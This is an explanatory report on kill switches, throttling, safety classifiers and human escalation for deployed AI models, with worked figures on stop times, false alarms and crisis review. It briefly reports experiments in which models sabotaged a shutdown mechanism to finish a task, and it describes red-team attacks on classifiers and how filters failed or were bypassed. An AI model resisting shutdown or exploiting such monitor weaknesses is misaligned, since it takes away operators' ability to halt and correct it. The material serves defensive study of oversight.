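# Kill switches, throttling and real-time escalation for deployed generative AI

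## What it means to stop a deployed model

A generative AI model produces text, images, code or other output in reply to a request. It is deployed when a company offers it to users, and it may then answer thousands of requests a second, with no one at the company reading most of the replies. Some replies do harm. They may explain how to make a weapon, encourage someone's suicidal thoughts, or contain a command that wipes a customer's database. Testing before release catches some of these problems, but the company also needs a way to act while harm is happening. This is popularly called a kill switch, a term that covers any prepared means of quickly halting a deployed model, feature or agent without writing and releasing new code.

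In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) argues that several firms share control of a running AI system, and that a halt at one point can leave the activity going at another. Perez therefore thinks the term "kill switch" is misleading, because it suggests one machine with one off position. This seems right as a description of the engineering, and the easiest way to see it is to follow a single request from the user's keyboard to the model and back.

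### The path of one request

A request to a deployed model can involve up to four parties. The user types it. The developer trained the model and usually hosts it, though a cloud host may run it instead. The deployer builds the model into a product or uses it in its own work. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, uses "AI model" for the program that turns inputs into outputs and "AI system" for the application that users meet, including its interface and content filters. Much of what people call stopping a model is stopping some part of the system around it.

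Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's support chatbot about a late delivery. The shop's application adds the shop's standing instructions and the earlier messages, then sends everything to the model's host. The host's gateway software checks the shop's access key, counts its requests and picks a server. At the gateway, the host can revoke a key, suspend an account or throttle it. Throttling means reducing how much a system may do (requests, computing power, users or functions) without turning it off. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 and found access controls and rate limits at all four. Anthropic's limits ran from 50 requests a minute on its first tier to 4,000 on its fourth.

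A gateway can sort requests only by what the host knows about them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Many safety filters are classifiers, models that score text or internal activity for a given kind of harm. A high score can block the request, cut off the reply or trigger an escalation, in which a set rule passes the case to a stricter safeguard or to a person with authority to act. Vendors differ in how much control they give deployers over the filters. According to Ansari, Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers, OpenAI offers a free classifier that works only if the deployer's program calls it, Amazon sells a configurable layer, and Google lets deployers set thresholds for four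 categories of harm while keeping some filters fixed. Two firms' filters can also act on the same request. For example, Google runs its own check for suspected child-abuse images on pictures that users send to Anthropic's models through Google's cloud.

A request that passes the filters reaches the inference servers, the machines that run the model and generate its reply. The model is a large file of numbers, called the weights, which the servers load. Shutting down the servers leaves this file intact, so a developer that keeps its weights private can resume service later or perform a rollback, which replaces the running version of a model, prompt or configuration with an earlier one. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot stop or roll back other people's copies. Ansari observes that there is no shared means of monitoring a copy on a private machine with no network supervisor,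 which leaves only controls on the hardware.

A company might also let the chatbot issue refunds. With enough abilities like this, the chatbot becomes an agent, a model with tools and credentials that takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. The model still only produces output. As Perez explains, when someone asks a model to send an email, the model only outputs a request, and a separate program with access to the account sends the email. That program is conventional software, so conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model writes.

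Perez lists six sites at which somebody can halt a running agent. With the application, the gateway, the filters and the weights added, the layers look like this:

| Layer | Who controls it | What a halt there achieves | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Deployer; the user can only leave | One product stops offering the model | The model, for every other customer |
| Gateway | Developer or cloud host | One key or account loses some or all access | The model for other accounts, and the deployer's own program |
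| Safety filters | Developer, cloud host or deployer | One kind of content stops | Everything the filter fails to recognise |
| Inference servers | Developer or cloud host | Those servers produce no new output | The agent's program, with instructions already issued |
| Model weights | Developer, or anyone with a copy | Nobody can restart the model from that copy | Copies elsewhere |
| Tools and credentials | Deployer and the tools' owners | The agent can no longer act through that tool | The model, and any other tool the program can try |
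| Processors and power | Chip maker, data centre, utility | Everything on that equipment stops | Programs on other machines |

Stopping a model at any layer does not undo messages already sent or payments already made. The party that first sees a problem also does not always control the right layer to stop it. For example, a shop hears its customers' complaints but can stop only its own chatbot, while the developer can stop the model for every business that uses its servers but may not learn of the complaints until later.

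### Cutting the power, or stopping first

Factory engineers worked on a version of this problem long before chatbots existed. The standard IEC 60204-1 sorts the ways a machine can stop into three categories. A related standard, ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop, which is triggered by a single human action and must override all other functions.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts at once. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial equipment, describes this as an uncontrolled stop, since the machine has no power left to brake with. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest under control, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power available afterwards. Cutting power at once is not always right, even in an emergency. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*, a trade article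 on the same three categories in an American standard, puts the emergency button in category 1. Perez points out that the running process in a chemical plant holds heat and pressure in check, so an abrupt halt may cause the release that the operators feared.

Engineers devised these categories for motors, so they apply to software only by analogy. For a chatbot, a category 0 stop kills the serving process mid-sentence. The user sees half an answer and an error message, which is usually harmless but would cut off a person in crisis. A category 1 stop refuses new requests, finishes or replaces the replies in progress, switches users to a fallback (such as a weaker model, a fixed message or a human) and then takes the model offline. A category 2 stop pauses the conversation, perhaps so a person can read it, but keeps the model loaded so the chat can resume within seconds.

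The choice matters far more for an agent. Suppose an agent is moving the shop's customer records from one database to another. A category 0 stop revokes its credentials immediately, which may leave the records split between the two. Cutting the electricity can also destroy logs that investigators would need. A category 1 stop lets the agent finish or reverse its current step, prevents it from starting another, and then revokes its credentials. The aim is a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm and leaves no dangerous half-finished action. The agent can still act during the wind-down, however, which is a serious drawback when the agent itself is the hazard. In experiments that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, so software beyond the agent's reach has to manage the wind-down in such cases. A category 2 stop freezes the agent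 but leaves its credentials valid. This suits a pause for approval, but is a poor response when an attacker has taken over the agent.

Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* explains that an emergency stop in a factory is a "complementary protective measure", meaning a backup and not a primary means of reducing risk. A kill switch for a deployed model should play the same role, so a company is wrong to rely on it to make up for weak filters.

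### How long a stop takes

The time it takes to stop a deployed model runs from the first harmful output to the last. In that time, a person or monitor has to notice the harm, someone has to decide how to respond, and then the halt has to take effect.

time to stop = detection + decision + execution

If harmful outputs arrive at a steady rate, their total is simple to work out:

harmful outputs = requests per second × harmful share × time to stop in seconds

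If a service handles 1,000 requests a second and 0.1% of them draw a harmful reply, it produces one harmful reply a second. Suppose the operator needs 10 minutes to detect the problem, 20 to decide and 1 to execute the halt. Over those 31 minutes, the service produces 1,860 harmful replies, with 600 during detection, 1,200 during the decision and 60 during execution. An instant switch would have prevented only the last 60, while cutting the decision to 2 minutes would have prevented 1,080.

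An operator can save time by deciding in advance when to stop a model. A circuit breaker, for example, is software that automatically cuts off a component when a measured error or risk rate passes a threshold, and tests it before restoring it. Throttling can also save time, because an operator can justify it on weaker evidence than a full stop. If the operator in the example had cut traffic to a tenth at the moment of detection, the remaining 21 minutes would have produced 126 harmful outputs instead of 1,260. But it would also have turned away more than 1.1 million requests, nearly all of them harmless.

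Detection time depends on the share of replies the operator reviews. If reviewers check a random one in 10,000 replies and the model produces one harmful reply a second, they will come across a harmful one about every 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. To find one in ten minutes, on average, they would have to check about one reply in 600 and recognise the harmful one when they saw it.

This calculation counts every harmful output equally, though one may be an insult and another a working recipe for a poison. It also assumes a steady rate, when the real rate may climb as people share a trick for getting around the safeguards. For an agent, the time to stop extends past the model's last output, until the last instruction it issued has taken effect.

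Deciding to stop a machine can take up most of the time needed to stop it, even when the switch is a marked button that anyone may press. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026, his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, though two cases are little evidence that the campaign worked.

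### From one answer to every user

All four vendors in Ansari's survey already have partial versions of an off-switch, mostly procedures for suspending customers and retiring models. Their existence matters legally because plaintiffs in product liability cases often try to show a design defect, meaning a fault in the design itself, by pointing to a safer design that was feasible.

The narrowest response is to halt a single reply and leave the rest of the conversation alone. A wider one is to hand the conversation from the model to a person. Beyond that, the host can act on a whole account. Anthropic's policy, according to Ansari, goes from throttling to suspension to termination. The operator can also throttle the service for all users, turn off one feature with a feature flag (a setting that takes effect without new code), or roll back to an earlier version. The widest response is to withdraw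 the model from everyone. Agents don't fit this scale well, because halting even one mid-task may require different firms to act on the model, the program and the credentials.

A narrow stop leaves harmless use running, but the operator has to know fairly precisely where the harm is coming from. An operator who knows less can still make a wide stop, though it also cuts off people who were doing nothing wrong.

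## Checking and halting a single response

A model can write a reply in seconds, so an operator can only halt it before the user reads anything harmful if the halt is automatic. Classifiers decide when to halt a reply. Anthropic has published more detail than most about how its classifiers work, so many of the public numbers are Anthropic's measurements of its own product.

### From the request to the cut

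A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a filter can act at several points. An input classifier acts first, scoring the request before the model writes anything. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on Opus 5 also cover memory, files and web search results. An attached document can set off the filter even if the user's question was innocent.

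Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained such filters from a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote sample questions and answers for each category, and the classifiers learned from these to distinguish permitted content from forbidden content. The company can change what the filter blocks by rewriting the list and retraining the classifiers, without changing the main model.

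After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished reply will be harmful, given the text so far. If the estimate passes a threshold, the server stops sending the reply. Sharma and colleagues tested both classifiers on a sample of prompts that people had written to attack the system. A model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it further to 0.5%.

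An output classifier that receives only the reply can misjudge it, because "yes, but use twice as much" could refer to flour or to something dangerous. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the request. It needed about 50% more computing than the earlier pair of filters, so they looked for a check that used less computing to run before it.

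They settled on a probe. As a model processes a token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, which the servers have to compute anyway. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

probability of harm at a token = σ(weights · activations + constant)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the method takes about 377,000 operations per token for an example model with 46 layers, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

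A probe for this job is hard to train because it has to score every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful reply and a harmless one may share the same harmless first paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout it. Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, which makes it less likely that one odd word will halt a reply.

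In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, with no person involved. The final score for an escalated exchange is 55% of the probe's score plus 45% of the classifier's.

An earlier method, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024 under the name "circuit breakers", also worked on activations. It trains a model to divert internal activity that leads towards harmful output, so that the model produces something useless instead. The name causes confusion because the method has little in common with a software circuit breaker, which cuts off a component from outside. The 2024 method changes the model itself and gives the operator no separate switch.

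Cunningham and colleagues cite it among several methods that fine-tune (further train) the model. Their own system only reads the model's activations and leaves the decision to software outside the model. This seems better for an operator who may need to change the rules quickly. It may also last longer, since Ansari finds that controls on the host's platform can persist when fine-tuning removes those inside a model. However, a probe depends on one model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe.

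### Delay or partial exposure

Chat products usually stream a reply, showing each token as the model produces it. They can instead hold back the whole reply and check it once, which *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) calls "full detection" and describes as the main approach at the time. The paper proposes a monitor that runs in parallel with the model and checks each new token. To train it, the researchers built a set of 29,000 prompts and replies with labels on individual tokens.

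Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and a reply runs to 500 tokens. With full detection, the user waits ten seconds and then gets the whole reply at once. With streaming, the first words appear almost immediately, but the classifier may not recognise a harmful reply from them. If it needs 40 tokens of harmful text before its score passes the threshold, the user will already have received those tokens when the stream stops.

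The operator can compromise by holding back the most recent tokens:

added delay = tokens held back ÷ tokens per second

Holding back 50 tokens would delay the reply by one second and would have hidden all 40 harmful tokens. It would not fully hide a harmful reply that took 80 tokens to recognise. An application can also wipe a partial reply from the screen, but by then the user may have read or copied it.

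A partial reply matters more for some harms than for others. The first 40 tokens of a long technical procedure are probably of little use, but a single sentence can hurt a person in crisis. A company could reasonably stream answers about programming but hold back answers in conversations about self-harm until it has checked them.

The signal to stop also has to reach the software that sends the text. Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack their system, and one participant's attack was correctly flagged by the classifier. But a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words, so the participant seemed to have beaten the system completely. This is a good reason to test the whole path and not only the classifier.

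### Refusing, cutting off or switching models

If the input classifier flags a message, the system can refuse before the model writes anything. If the flag comes later, the system cuts the stream. The deployer's software has to detect both cases. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers, explains that a halted stream ends with the stop reason "refusal" and a category such as "cyber". The response still arrives with HTTP code 200, which web software treats as a success, so a furniture shop that monitored only its error rate would miss that its chatbot was leaving customers with half a sentence. The shop's program also has to remove or rephrase the message that caused the refusal, or the filter will keep refusing later messages.

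A third option is to reroute the request to a weaker model. In Anthropic's own apps, when Opus 5's cybersecurity filter blocks a request, the app reruns it on the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead. Businesses that connect their own software to the model get no automatic switch unless they set one up, according to Anthropic.

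Rerouting to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the original model's capability. The weaker model can still explain a laboratory result well, but it offers less help to someone designing a pathogen. It may be just as bad as a stronger model at talking to a suicidal user, however, so the fallback for that kind of harm needs to be a fixed message or a person.

### What the filters cost on real traffic

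About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the first system that Sharma and colleagues tested, and none extracted detailed answers to all ten test questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the system was almost unusable because it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

A later version covered only chemical weapons. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In automated tests, the model blocked 95% of attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. However, the human attackers had tested the first system, not this one, so the best evidence of resistance to attack comes from a different filter than the best evidence of low added refusals and computing. When the researchers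 applied the improved method to the original, wider list of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues ran their 2026 system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real requests without affecting the replies. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. They compared four designs:

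| Design | Computing cost (earlier filters = 100) | Real queries refused | Serious weaknesses found by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The saving in computing is large and convincing. The 3.5% is a share of the earlier filters' computing, not the model's. If those filters added about a quarter to the computing needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the new system would add less than 1%. This is a rough estimate, because the two papers measured different setups.

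The other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the earlier filters refused only 0.073%. The evidence that the new filters are stronger is also thin. Attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the earlier filters' rate. That is encouraging, but numbers this small could partly reflect luck, and the test questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

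### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that covered a much broader range of subjects. These were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers to train a rival. The classifiers sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said more than 95% of sessions were unaffected, according to The Decoder, so up to one session in 20 may have triggered a filter. The system in the 2026 paper flagged one query in 2,000, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's filters covered more subjects.

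Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that a small error is less likely to let a dangerous one through. In a related post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block every prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, as well as high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses). Low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, often gets through, though the margin catches a large fraction of it. The classifiers should block benign work, such as debugging, only by mistake.

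Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon researchers reported a way around the cyber filter and a government order took Fable 5 offline in June. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In August it rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, by then Opus 5. The reduction suggests that most of the original fallbacks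 involved requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer once the classifier could identify them.

Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch but is still more likely to trigger than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

Outsiders have had trouble checking these claims. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days.

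### Why most alarms are false

When harmful messages are rare, nearly all the messages an accurate filter flags can be harmless. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million messages, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 5,000 harmless ones.

share of alarms that are real = 95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

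The share of flagged messages that are harmful is low because harmful messages are rare. Catching all 100 of them would raise the share only to about 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would raise it to 16%. The same reasoning applies to the 2026 system, which flagged 0.05% of real traffic. If one query in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of its refusals could be correct, even if it caught every harmful query.

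This is why the response to an alarm should depend on the strength of the evidence. If the company in the example suspended an account at every alarm, it would suspend about 53 harmless users for each harmful one. If it ran a second classifier instead, the harmless users would probably notice nothing. If the second classifier had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 90 harmful messages and 25 harmless ones would still be flagged. Of the remaining alarms, 78% would be real, which would make a refusal much easier to justify.

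Real filters would do worse than this, because two classifiers trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes. A second check is therefore most useful when it works differently from the first. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their filters ranked a set of attacks. The probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with a classifier gave better protection than combining the two classifiers.

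A company can then choose its action based on how likely harm is. A weak alarm triggers another automatic check, and a stronger one sends the request to a weaker model or blocks the reply. Suspending an account or alerting a person should require still more evidence. But a 1.9% chance of harm can justify a refusal if the harm is terrible, which is essentially Anthropic's case for blocking nearly all biology at first. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

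### Scoring the whole conversation

Some harm becomes apparent only across several messages. A user might mention losing a job, say an hour later that nobody would miss them, and then ask where the nearest high bridge is. A classifier that received only the last question, which a tourist might also ask, would have little reason to stop the answer, but the earlier messages make the risk plain.

Looking at a whole conversation also helps with false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 0.5% per message, a company that ended a chat at the first alarm would cut off 9.5% of harmless 20-message conversations. If it waited for three alarms, it would cut off about one in 7,500, while a conversation with five harmful messages would still almost always reach three.

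That calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that false alarms are independent. A toxicology student may set off the filter with every question, so counting alarms would not distinguish the student from a poisoner. A classifier that scores the full text is more likely to tell them apart because it can consider the person's intent. Waiting for a third alarm also means that two harmful replies may already have gone out. Sending each flagged message to a weaker model in the meantime would reduce that risk with little inconvenience to the student.

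Misuse can also be spread over several conversations or accounts, where a filter on one chat cannot find it. Anthropic says it analyses past use for such patterns as well as running live classifiers. This analysis comes too late to stop the replies it examines, but it can still justify action against an account.

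## Passing a conversation to a human

When a filter blocks a question about making nerve gas, the company can often do nothing more. Blocking a reply does much less to protect someone who has written that they plan to kill themselves tonight, or the people another user plans to attack. The user may still act offline, so the company may have to bring in another person.

On a shop's website, a support worker can take over the chat from the chatbot. Under OpenAI's procedures for ChatGPT, a reviewer reads a flagged conversation and decides whether to notify someone or close the account, but doesn't talk to the user. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom users could reach through ChatGPT, and warned that this would take time.

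The table lists the steps that OpenAI and Anthropic describe, from mildest to most drastic. A case may skip some steps.

| Step | Trigger | Who acts | How fast | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis message and hotline | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The model, or a classifier beside it | Seconds | The software misses the signs, or the user ignores the number |
| More careful model | Signs of acute distress | Routing software | Seconds | The software misses the signs, or the new model lacks the background |
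| End of the chat | Persistent abuse (Claude) or fixation on violence (ChatGPT) | The model or other software | Seconds | The user opens a new chat, or loses their only support |
| Human review | A flag from automated systems | Trained staff | OpenAI aims for under an hour for self-harm notices | The queue grows, or the reviewer misjudges the case |
| Notice to a parent or trusted contact | A reviewer confirms a serious concern | OpenAI | After review | Nobody has enrolled, or the contact doesn't see the message |
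| Account suspension | A breach of the rules on violence | OpenAI | At once after the decision | The user opens another account |
| Referral to police | Imminent and credible risk to others, or to a teenager whose parents OpenAI can't reach | Staff, with expert advice | No stated target | The threshold is too high, or police visit a harmless person |

The last steps depend on who is in danger. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to police, to respect users' privacy. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, April 2026) likewise mentions police only for harm to others. So for a suicidal adult, the furthest step in these documents is a message to a contact the user chose in advance. ChatGPT may urge the user to call emergency services, but the user has to make the call. For teenagers, OpenAI said in September 2025 that it might involve the authorities if the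 user were at imminent risk of suicide and it could not reach the parents.

### What the software does first

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to answer suicidal statements with sympathy, refuse to give instructions for self-harm and name a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Separate classifiers block replies that go against this training, with stronger protection for minors and for people who haven't logged in. Anthropic runs a self-harm classifier on chats with Claude. When it detects a risk, a banner appears with ways to call a helpline or chat with a trained professional. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide, so some fiction writers will see the banner.

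Unlike a helpline number in the model's own reply, a banner should still appear when the model responds badly. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The classifiers had also failed, usually by underestimating how serious the content was.

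The next step is to switch the conversation to a different model. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The company said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Anthropic, by contrast, switches to a weaker model for questions about chemistry and hacking.

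A more careful model still needs access to what the user said earlier. In 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT context about risks of self-harm and harm to others that become clear only over time. In the company's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with the summaries and without them, so the extra caution seems to do little harm to everyday chats.

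Software can also end the chat. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes a feature the company developed mainly in case the model has welfare worth protecting. Claude may end a chat when a user keeps making abusive or harmful requests after several attempts to redirect them, or when the user asks it to. The user can't send more messages in that chat but can immediately open a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so the feature is a very weak safeguard against misuse. Anthropic also tells Claude not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

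OpenAI has since chosen a different rule for violence. On 30 October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user showed signs of fixating on violence or seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI promised to start the rollout within weeks but did not define the warning signs.

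### What reviewers can do

OpenAI's automated systems flag accounts using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and software that recognises known files. Trained staff then read the conversation around the flag, because the same sentence could come from a crime writer or from someone planning violence. They also look for patterns in the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for a more detailed review or ban the account.

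In May 2026, OpenAI added a further option for adults at risk of suicide, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case. If they agree that it may be serious, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up in a worrying way. The message includes advice on how to check in but no transcript.

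OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour, which is quick for a staffed service but slow for a crisis. A user who sends a message a minute could send the model 60 messages in an hour, so the automatic safeguards have to keep working during the review.

Enrolment is probably a bigger weakness. NPR (2026) found in September that ChatGPT did not mention Trusted Contact to a new user during account setup. When asked directly, the chatbot at first suggested that the user was thinking of a different app. The feature also didn't work in voice chats. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. If one in ten at-risk users had enrolled, the feature would send no notice about the other nine, even with flawless detection and review.

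Parents who link their account to their teenager's have had a similar service since September 2025. They can't read the chats, but OpenAI may notify them after staff confirm possible signs of acute distress. In July 2026, the company began telling parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence.

A ban should cover every account that the same person holds. OpenAI tries to detect new accounts from banned users and lets users appeal. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, describes a case in which this system failed. In June 2025, software flagged an account, staff reviewed it, and OpenAI banned the user but did not tell the police because it had not identified credible and imminent planning. The user later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's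 name became public that the attacker had used a second account, so the ban had not ended the person's access to the model.

By the time of the February 2026 letter, OpenAI had changed its referral criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before staff can treat the risk as imminent and credible. Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases. O'Leary said the company would refer the same account under the new rules. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of repeat offenders. DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police.

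OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI has promised a fuller report in early 2027.

### Why a person can't read every alarm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts the number of weekly users at more than 900 million. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) combines the two figures:

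900,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,350,000 people a week

That is about 8,000 people an hour. The share is a year old and OpenAI calls it an initial estimate, so the true number could be quite different. But it gives a sense of the scale. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each person and spent 30 hours a week reading cases, OpenAI would need this many reviewers:

1,350,000 × 10 minutes ÷ 1,800 minutes = 7,500 reviewers

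A company of OpenAI's size could hire 7,500 reviewers, but that would be enough only if the software flagged each person once and never flagged anyone else. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter filter would miss too many real cases. If one alarm in five were correct, it would need 37,500 reviewers just to read the conversations. Giving each of the 1.35 million people a 45-minute conversation with a counsellor would take 33,750 counsellors, even with no false alarms. These figures leave out other emergencies, such as psychosis or mania. About 0.07% of weekly users, or 630,000 people, show possible signs of these, and some of them are also in the first group.

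The work grows in proportion to the number of users, so small companies face the same burden relative to their size. At ten minutes a case and with perfect detection, any provider with the same share of users at risk would need one reviewer for every 120,000 weekly users. A service with a million weekly users would need eight or nine. It would need more to cover nights, weekends and several languages, and false alarms would multiply the work.

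So the software has to select which cases reviewers see. A team of 100 reviewers could read 18,000 cases a week, or one in 75 of the people in OpenAI's estimate. The threshold for human review depends on staffing as well as danger. If more people than usual were in distress one week, the same team would have to leave unread some serious cases it would normally review, or fall behind. If there were only enough staff for the average load, one hour with twice the usual number of cases would create a backlog that took the whole shift an hour to clear. The wait for everyone who came next would then use up OpenAI's one-hour target.

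### How chatbots respond in tests

Most people in crisis will deal only with the software, so how it replies matters more than any other step. The companies' own tests show clear improvement. OpenAI tested its October 2025 version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and graded the replies automatically. 91% complied with its guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. In a separate comparison of 630 replies, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

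These scores measure how well the model follows OpenAI's guidelines, which is not quite the same as good care. In the company's mental health tests, clinicians judging the same replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A model could therefore score 91% and still give many answers that a reasonable psychiatrist would dislike.

Anthropic tested single messages separately from longer conversations. In its hardest test, it gave a newer model a real conversation that an older Claude model had conducted, sometimes badly, and checked whether the newer one could put it right. The figures are the share of appropriate responses:

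| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over an older model's conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.5 failed 1.4% of the time when tested with a single message and in 14% of scenarios that ran over several turns. Some of the gap comes from stricter marking, because the longer test also checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and avoids pushing helplines too hard. But a company that published only the single-message result would give a badly misleading picture of how its model handles a long conversation with someone in distress. Anthropic ran the tests without the standing instructions that Claude gets on its own site, so results there may be better.

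OpenAI reports more than 95% reliability on long conversations that it chose because they were likely to cause failures. This is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote and graded the test itself, and neither company's scores measure how a model performs over weeks of use by the same person.

Outside tests have found worse results. Moen (2026) summarizes published studies in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, an article on a wellness app's website. In one study, GPT-4o listed tall bridges for a user who had just lost a job. In another, none of 29 mental health chatbots met a full standard for crisis response. In a third, a health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 scenarios about suicidal thoughts. Some of these products are now old, and GPT-4o did much worse than its successor in OpenAI's own comparison.

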